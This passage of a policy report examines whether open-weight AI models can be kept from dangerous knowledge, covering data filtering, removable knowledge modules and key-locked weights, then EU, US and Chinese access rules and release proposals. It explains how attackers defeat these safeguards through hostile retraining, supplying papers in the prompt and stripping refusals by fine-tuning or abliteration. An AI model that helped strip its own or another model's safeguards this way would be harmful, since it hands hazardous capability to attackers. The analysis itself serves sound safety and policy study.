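A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. An attacker can therefore supply the missing knowledge by connecting the model to a search engine or a folder of papers.

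Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail these questions even when it was given the answer. But none of the defences tested worked when the model was both retrained and given the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model adds little. That is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a long project where the hard part is knowing which of several hundred papers to trust. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than novices, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would be a poor research assistant even with access to a whole library. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

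### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

Amodei's July post on open weights mentioned a different approach, which researchers at the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes the method, called GRAM, which adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model for each hazardous subject. Training on general text updates the general weights as usual. Training on virology text always updates the virology module, but updates the general weights only some of the time. Specialist knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can delete.

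Their main test used a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed about as much knowledge as never training on the subject, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Each module can be on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions:

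2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

With filtering, a developer would have to train 16 separate models.

GRAM also works better than filtering when labels are imperfect, which matters because nobody can label the whole internet correctly. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of their data and compared each model's performance on the forbidden subjects with that of an ordinary model at different points in training. The filtered model performed like an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, and the GRAM model like one 60% of the way through. Much of predicting a virology paper is predicting ordinary English, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how much virology the model learned.

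GRAM resisted hostile retraining about as well as filtering did, but the test was mild. The attacker had about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect that a larger attack would recover part of the knowledge from either kind of model. They measured only how well the models predicted text, and they don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

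The developer of an open-weight model could remove the hazardous modules, publish the rest, and send one of them to a vaccine laboratory it had vetted. The laboratory could then run the complete model on its own server without showing its research to anyone. Of the three approaches, only this one could give specialists a private model with full knowledge while keeping the hazardous part from the public.

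The safeguard would still depend on every laboratory keeping its module secret. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module has 49 million parameters and takes up about 100 megabytes, so an employee could carry one out on a memory stick. A leaked module would work with every public copy of the model, and the developer couldn't recall it.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing all of a model's weights but locking some of its knowledge with a secret key. The key rearranges about 5% of the weights, and only the rearranged model can use the restricted knowledge. A small model taught 400 invented biographies this way recalled all of them with the key and none without it. An attacker who retrained the public version on half of the biographies learned nothing about the others, and having 90% of the key was almost useless.

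Invented biographies are an easy case, though, because knowing one person's salary doesn't help an attacker work out another's. Facts in virology are connected, so an attacker who knew half of them might recover more. El Feghali and colleagues also do not prove that no one can work out the key from the weights. If someone did, everyone who had downloaded the model would already have the restricted knowledge on their computer. With GRAM, the public files would not contain that knowledge.

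### What specialists lose

A toxicologist treating a poisoned patient needs to know how the poison works, and a virologist needs to know what makes a virus spread. A filter that withholds this information from attackers also withholds it from these specialists.

The finding that filtering did not harm unrelated abilities gives these two little reassurance. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genomics out of their tests of general ability because those subjects overlap too much with the knowledge they were trying to remove. Their blocklist also caught many harmless documents, and an infectious-disease doctor could easily need information from some of them.

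Glarou and Jaggi measured the damage to a neighbouring subject, biology. In their largest model, the error on medical questions rose by 4.09 on their scale, as they intended, while the error rose by 0.59 on biology questions and 0.16 on general questions. Filtering alone accounted for 0.44 of the biology increase.

Specialists can't easily restore the missing knowledge, either. A vaccine laboratory that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own papers is doing the same thing as the attacker in these experiments, and the model resists both equally well. The gap may also be harder to notice than a refusal, because a model trained on no text about nerve agents might still answer a question about them fluently.

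Most other professionals would lose very little from filtering. A family solicitor or a court that translates rulings has no need for virology. Filtering could also make it safer to remove a model's refusals. If the Swiss Federal Supreme Court removed the refusals from a model that had never learned about biological weapons, the model could summarise accounts of violent crimes, and a thief who copied the weights would gain no knowledge of those weapons.

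Security teams are in the hardest position, because they need much the same knowledge as attackers. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. A cybersecurity module would at least give vetted defenders access to all of the model's knowledge, but a team without the module might find the public model much less useful during a break-in.

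### How far the tests are from current models

Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the largest model in these experiments.

| Method | Largest model attacked | Hostile retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million tokens | Resisted strongly |
| Removable modules (Roland and colleagues) | 5 billion | 0.5 million tokens | About as resistant as filtering |
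| Filtering plus reverse training (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens | Caught up with an unfiltered model |
| Secret key (El Feghali and colleagues) | 180 million | 200 invented biographies | Nothing leaked |

Encouragingly, as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting the virology module left them further behind ordinary models of the same size in virology knowledge. But after the deletion, the larger models still knew more virology than the smaller ones. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure that it ever will.

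Filtering is the only one of these methods that developers are known to have used on large open-weight models, and the results are mixed. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues report that the company later tested the filtering and found it ineffective. They think success may depend on the details of the filtering, which developers rarely publish. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. Moonshot's cuts to the hacking material in Kimi's training data had only a modest effect, and there seems to be no public test of how quickly retraining would reverse that effect.

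A toxicologist who wants a private model today can put the relevant handbook pages in the prompt. This works with filtered models as well as unfiltered ones, and it makes the answers easier to check.

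## Which access policies are in force or proposed, and what they mean for professionals

No technical safeguard yet works reliably once a model's weights are published, so limits on who gets a powerful open-weight model must come from governments or from developers' own release policies. As of December 2026, no general law in the European Union or the United States stops a law firm or hospital from downloading an open-weight model, running it privately or removing its refusals. Most rules apply to the companies that publish models, but a firm can take on some of the same duties, for example if it publishes an altered model or uses one to decide who gets a loan.

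### The EU AI Act and its open-source exemption

The EU AI Act separates providers, who develop an AI model or system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use a system in their work. Its special rules for general-purpose models such as Qwen and Kimi became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

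A provider normally has to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on its model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two requirements but must still follow a copyright policy and publish the summary. A hospital could use the summary to learn roughly what data a model was trained on.

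Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a model qualifies for the exemption only if its developer publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use, and the licence lets people use, alter and share the model freely. A licence that makes some large companies get separate permission doesn't meet this standard. GLM-5.3 may fall outside the exemption because its licence requires a security review from certain very large businesses. GLM-5.3-Flash, which is under the MIT licence, has a much better claim to the exemption.

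The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses such a risk. Whatever the licence, providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duty to protect against theft can matter only before an open-weight model is released.

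A firm that only runs one of these models has nothing to file under the general-purpose rules. If the Commission restricted a model, the order would go to the provider, and a copy on a hospital's server would keep working. Whether the hospital could lawfully keep using it might depend on the order's terms. So far the Commission has focused on larger companies. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

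European firms should check whether a model's licence prohibits use in the EU, an unusual term that some developers include. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that nevertheless builds such a model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider.

Other duties under the Act depend on how a firm uses AI. The strictest apply to high-risk systems, including tools that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or help the police judge how reliable evidence is. A July amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, according to Botmonster Tech's *EU AI Act rules and deadlines for developers in 2026* (2026). Fadilpašić (2026) warns small businesses in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* that the Act's transparency rules have applied since August. A law firm that builds a chatbot for its website must make clear to visitors that they are talking to a machine. A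 newsroom that publishes AI-written text on matters of public interest must disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

### When altering a model makes a firm its provider

A firm that changes a model can become the provider of a new one if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines presume such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold still appears to apply, since the Commission's *General FAQ* repeats it and there seems to be no later replacement. The *General FAQ* adds that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

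Refusal removal falls far below this threshold. A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six. Suppose a model with 27 billion parameters learned from 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba gave for the earlier Qwen3 family, and a firm removes its refusals by training it on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total:

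- Original training: 6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 operations
- One-third of that: about 1.9 × 10^24
- Refusal removal: 6 × 27 billion × 10 million ≈ 1.6 × 10^18

The firm would have to do about 1.2 million times as much training to reach the threshold. It may also need only a few hundred examples rather than ten thousand. Abliteration usually takes even less computing, because the user mostly runs the model on some prompts and then edits the weights.

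A firm often can't find out how much computing the original training took. For this case, Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes fallback thresholds of a third of 10^25 operations if the original model poses a systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. Even the lower threshold is about 20,000 times the amount in the example.

The one-third guide is convenient for firms, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. Abliteration made the Swiss court's Llama model answer far more harmful requests, and a regulator could reasonably call that a significant change. The guidelines aren't binding, though they show how the Commission plans to enforce the Act. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the assessment is case by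 case. A firm that removes refusals can therefore be fairly confident, but not certain, that it hasn't become a provider.

Publishing a modified model is riskier. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider stays responsible for changes below the threshold, except when someone puts the modified model on the market under their own name or trademark. A law firm that posts an "uncensored" Qwen under its own name could therefore take on a provider's duties.

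Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model in-house doesn't always exempt it from the Act either. This matters mostly to companies that train large models for their own use, since an ordinary fine-tune is too small to count.

A firm can also become a provider by changing what a model is used for. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that anyone who repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use may become the provider of the new high-risk system. No computing-power threshold applies. A bank could do this by giving an unaltered model a page of instructions.

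| What the firm does with an open-weight model | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Runs it unaltered to summarise files | Deployer, with few duties |
| Removes its refusals and keeps the copy private | Probably the same |
| Publishes the altered copy under its own name | May become the model's provider |
| Builds a tool that scores loan applicants | Probably provider of a high-risk system, with duties from December 2027 |

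### American rules on models and their users

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, studied powerful models with public weights, as required by an executive order from President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. According to Toh and Jain, the agency found that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the models and act if they became more dangerous. The findings were not binding, and they predate open-weight models that can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network.

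The current administration reviews new frontier models under a voluntary scheme. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that open-weight models from American companies are exempt and that the White House has no plans to publish the framework. A hospital that downloads Amazon's Ergo therefore can't assume that the government has reviewed it. The hospital may find more published government testing of a Chinese model such as GLM-5.2 than of Ergo.

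Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but calls the exemption a mistake, because ordinary use of open models, like that of closed ones, poses foreseeable risks. This seems right, because the exemption leaves out the models for which discovering a risk late would do the most harm.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Neither is aimed at firms that run someone else's model. Laws about particular uses of AI are more likely to affect those firms. For example, Illinois has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that discriminate, regardless of whose server the model runs on.

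Governments also restrict the AI they use themselves. In early 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state government devices. These orders mainly concerned the company's app, which sends data to China. A state agency that wants to run DeepSeek's weights on its own machines should ask its lawyers whether the order covers the weights too. The federal defence policy law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI out of its systems. A contractor should read its contract before using any Chinese model for government work, even offline.

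### What followed the ban discussed in July

The push in July to ban Chinese models came from inside the administration. Forlini reported that the president was considering a ban with a small group of advisers, who wanted to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect the American lead. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on 23 July that he did not support a ban.

Officials were also considering other measures. On 22 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese companies with sanctions and trade restrictions if they stole intellectual property through large-scale distillation, according to Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026). In September, Lawfare described another possible measure, making companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

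By early December none of this had become a general ban. The disclosure rule that officials discussed would still let companies use Chinese models. The nearest thing to a ban in Congress is a bill Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 to prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology. The Atlantic Council says the more recent ideas echo Hawley's proposal and argues that the government should "regulate conduct, not code". If Hawley's bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, supporters would have to reintroduce it.

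Placing Moonshot on the Entity List, where Z.ai already is, would not by itself stop a law firm from running Kimi weights it already had. Full financial sanctions could make any dealing with Moonshot risky, including paying for a commercial licence. Liability for hosts would probably have the widest effect, because Hugging Face and the cloud companies might remove Chinese models rather than risk a lawsuit. Firms that rent access from those hosts would then have to switch models, though a firm with its own verified copy could keep using it.

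### Export controls

Export law usually controls a product by requiring a licence to send it abroad. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule applied this requirement to model weights for the first time in January 2025. Gomes points out that the rule covered certain closed models but excluded any whose weights were public. The exclusion was practical, since anyone abroad can already download published weights.

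Companies never had to comply with that control. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, that it would rescind the rule. It removed the text on 19 November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). In August, Cheung and Wang concluded in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that Washington had no legal tool for controlling published weights, and the November rule does not create one.

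Closed models are easier to control than open-weight ones. The June order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 required a licence before any foreign person could use the model. Khawam notes that the order treated access to a hosted model as an export. That worked because Anthropic could switch the model off. Khawam argues that once a developer has published the weights, export controls can help only if they apply at the right chokepoints.

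Chips are one such chokepoint, and the November rule concentrates on them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two changes that matter here:

- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and some other countries.
- They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet certain conditions.

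The first change is meant to stop Chinese developers from training advanced models on rented American chips. If it works, professionals will eventually have weaker Chinese models to download. The second could delay a hospital in São Paulo that wants to buy an eight-card server for its patients' records, because the supplier may need a licence even though the rule is not aimed at hospitals. The new country list does not affect a solicitor in London.

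Controlling weights directly would be much harder on legitimate users. An article in Just Security explains that developers would have to check who their customers were, which would end open access. It adds that export controls do little about misuse within the United States, where a criminal could still download the same model.

### Free speech and licensing

Any American law requiring developers to get permission before publishing weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In the 1990s, federal appeals courts treated source code as protected speech in disputes over the export of encryption software, because programmers use code to communicate ideas. It is harder to argue that weights are protected speech, because people can't learn an author's ideas by reading billions of numbers.

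In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine, so the government could regulate their publication much as it regulates other products. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

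Where officials must approve speech in advance, American courts have long required that they decide quickly, that the applicant can get a prompt court hearing, and that the government justify any refusal. These would be sensible rules for model licences even if weights are not speech. An agency that could delay a decision for a year could prevent an open-weight release without refusing a licence. A clear definition of which models need a licence would matter just as much to a university that publishes small ones.

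A ban specifically on Chinese models would need a different justification from the one the Supreme Court accepted for TikTok. In January 2025 the court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, relying on the government's concern about the data TikTok collects. That concern doesn't apply well to a self-hosted model, because the user's data never goes to the developer. The government could instead cite a risk such as hidden faults in the weights, but CrowdStrike's old test of DeepSeek-R1 would be fairly weak evidence for banning Qwen.

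### Could anyone enforce a ban?

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. How hard a ban would be to implement depends a great deal on whom the government is trying to stop.

Regulation could probably stop new downloads from the main American websites. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* proposes that distributors such as cloud companies, GitHub and Hugging Face check that a foreign open model has passed American safety tests before hosting it. There are few large distributors, and they have lawyers and assets to protect. The same approach could work against "uncensored" copies, since a few accounts produce many of them.

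It is hard to stop people from using a model they already have. A 27-billion-parameter model fits on a memory stick and runs without an internet connection. Many variants also have other names, so an inspector who found one on a computer might have to work out which model it came from. The activity-comparison methods that researchers use to look for backdoors might help trace its origin, but not across a whole economy.

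A ban would therefore be most effective against the users who cause the least concern, such as hospitals with auditors and insurers. It might still stop some less determined criminals, but this is much more likely with a new release than with a model millions of people have already downloaded.

### China's choice between openness and control

Most of the capable open-weight models come from China, so Beijing may have more influence over their future supply than any Western government. It has good reasons to want the releases to continue. As Cheung and Wang explain, publishing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models, which partly makes up for China's shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Published weights also let Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to popular models.

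Beijing's other reason, which would be familiar to a Western law firm, is that government departments, banks and the military can run an open-weight model offline on classified data, and no foreign vendor can cut them off.

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes from Xi Jinping's July speech that the Chinese government hasn't decided how to balance openness and control. The Chinese term for "open source" is also vague. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* points out that Xinhua, the state news agency, used it for chip designs in March. Beijing could therefore keep its promise to support open source while closing its best models.

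Chinese scholars have proposed several ways to regulate access to AI models. Chen Bing of Nankai University presented a plan in May under which developers would register basic models with the government, while strategic models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would generally not publish models that bear directly on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, such as those whose weights could help someone make a biological weapon.

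None of this is law, but officials have started talking to companies. Cheung and Wang cite a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Sinica Podcast's *Trivium China Podcast* describes talks about export controls on model weights and training data. Some companies already keep models closed for commercial reasons. Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3 Max but has not released its weights, and ByteDance doesn't publish its Doubao models.

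Webster considers what might lead Beijing to intervene. A revolt by dissidents with open models seems unlikely, given how closely the state watches the internet. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more plausible, but in August Webster noted that Chinese models still lagged well behind American ones at hacking. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is much better at hacking than its predecessor. Either Beijing doesn't consider that level of ability too dangerous, or it hasn't yet decided what to do about it.

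### If the supply of new models dries up

Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that Chinese state support for open weights might not continue. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* links the possible end of open releases to AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI without depending on a foreign power. If open releases ended, the effects on professionals would be gradual. A firm's existing model would work as well as before, and hosting companies outside China could keep serving weights already released.

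The problems would come later, because nobody would be likely to fix faults in the old model and closed systems would keep improving. A solicitor who uses Qwen to summarise witness statements might not care for years, because the task doesn't get harder, but a security team would notice much sooner because attackers would be using newer tools.

The firm could also switch to a model from Amazon, Nvidia or Mistral and currently lose only a little capability, but this option depends on those companies continuing to publish models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) observes that American open releases are voluntary one-offs, so developers can't plan around the next one. A firm should keep both its copy of the weights and the software that runs them, and test a model from at least one other country.

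### Testing before release

Several proposals aim to allow most open-weight models but block dangerous ones. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests testing all AI models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, both before and after release. Any model, open or closed, from any country, would have to pass to enter the American market. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* focuses on Chinese models and rejects both a complete ban and inaction. It recommends that the government gather evidence first.

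A testing requirement would be fairly easy to enforce against large hosts. It would also suit confidential work well, because once a model had passed, a doctor could download it and use it without telling anyone what for. The burden on small developers would depend on which models had to be tested. A charity that fine-tunes a seven-billion-parameter model to sort letters can't pay for a biological weapons evaluation, and there is little reason to require one. The tests would also have to cover versions of the models with their refusals removed.

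### Access tiers and release zones

Toh and Jain propose sorting AI systems into three tiers, with regulators or an international standards body deciding who may use each. Models for learning would be open to everyone. Models for research and business could be open or require registration, depending on how capable they are. Frontier systems would never be downloadable, and vetted organisations would use them under formal agreements, with every access recorded.

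A system would go into the highest tier indicated by any of four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. Autonomy is hard to rate for open-weight models because the developer can't know in advance how users will set them up. One office may use a downloaded model only to answer questions, while another may let it run for days and change files.

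The top tier is also a poor fit for confidential work. A model as strong as the one Hugging Face used in July might be placed in that tier, and a security team could then use it only through someone else's system. The records might contain only names and times, which a criminal barrister could accept. If they included prompts, a third party would hold the barrister's confidential material, which self-hosting was supposed to prevent.

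Tse and colleagues leave the decision with developers. Their November framework puts a model in one of three zones:

- **Green.** The developer can publish the weights, because even altered versions pose an acceptable risk.
- **Yellow.** The developer restricts or delays the release, for example by giving the weights only to approved users.
- **Red.** The developer doesn't release the model.

To choose a zone, the developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after malicious retraining, and how well society could cope. An open-weight model reaches the danger threshold at a lower capability level than a closed one because the developer loses control of it once the weights are released. Models well below the frontier need only light checks, so the burden on small developers is small.

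The framework's weakness is enforcement, because it is voluntary and relies on an overall judgement rather than a score that outsiders could check. A company that badly wants to publish can easily convince itself that its model belongs in the green zone. Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 is encouraging, but Moonshot has no obligation to follow the framework. If a developer discovers after publication that a model belonged in the red zone, the framework can only shift the work of dealing with the risks to everyone else.

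### An antitrust safe harbour

The leading American AI laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and the copying of their models. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposes granting a laboratory this protection on the condition that it releases capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

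This proposal would help professionals more directly than the others, since it would give defence contractors and government lawyers a steady supply of American models to run privately. Congress could enforce the bargain by withdrawing protection from a company that broke its promise, and small developers would have no new duties. But a laboratory could decline the offer. The word "capable" is also vague, so a company might satisfy the terms with a model too weak for anyone to want. The plan would need a new law, and it wouldn't affect Chinese releases.

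| Proposal | Who could enforce it | Burden on small developers | Confidential use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Regulators, mainly through large hosts | Heavy unless small models are exempt | Good once a model has passed |
| Access tiers | Regulators or a standards body | Light for basic models | Poor for the strongest models |
| Release zones | Nobody outside the developer | Light below the frontier | Good in the green zone, possible in yellow |
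| Antitrust safe harbour | Congress, by withdrawing protection | None | Good, with more American models to download |

Some of these could work together. For instance, independent tests could determine a model's zone, and the safe harbour could supply models that had passed. Delivering yellow-zone weights to approved users looks especially promising for hospitals and large law firms, despite the risk of a leak. However, a sole practitioner might struggle to qualify.
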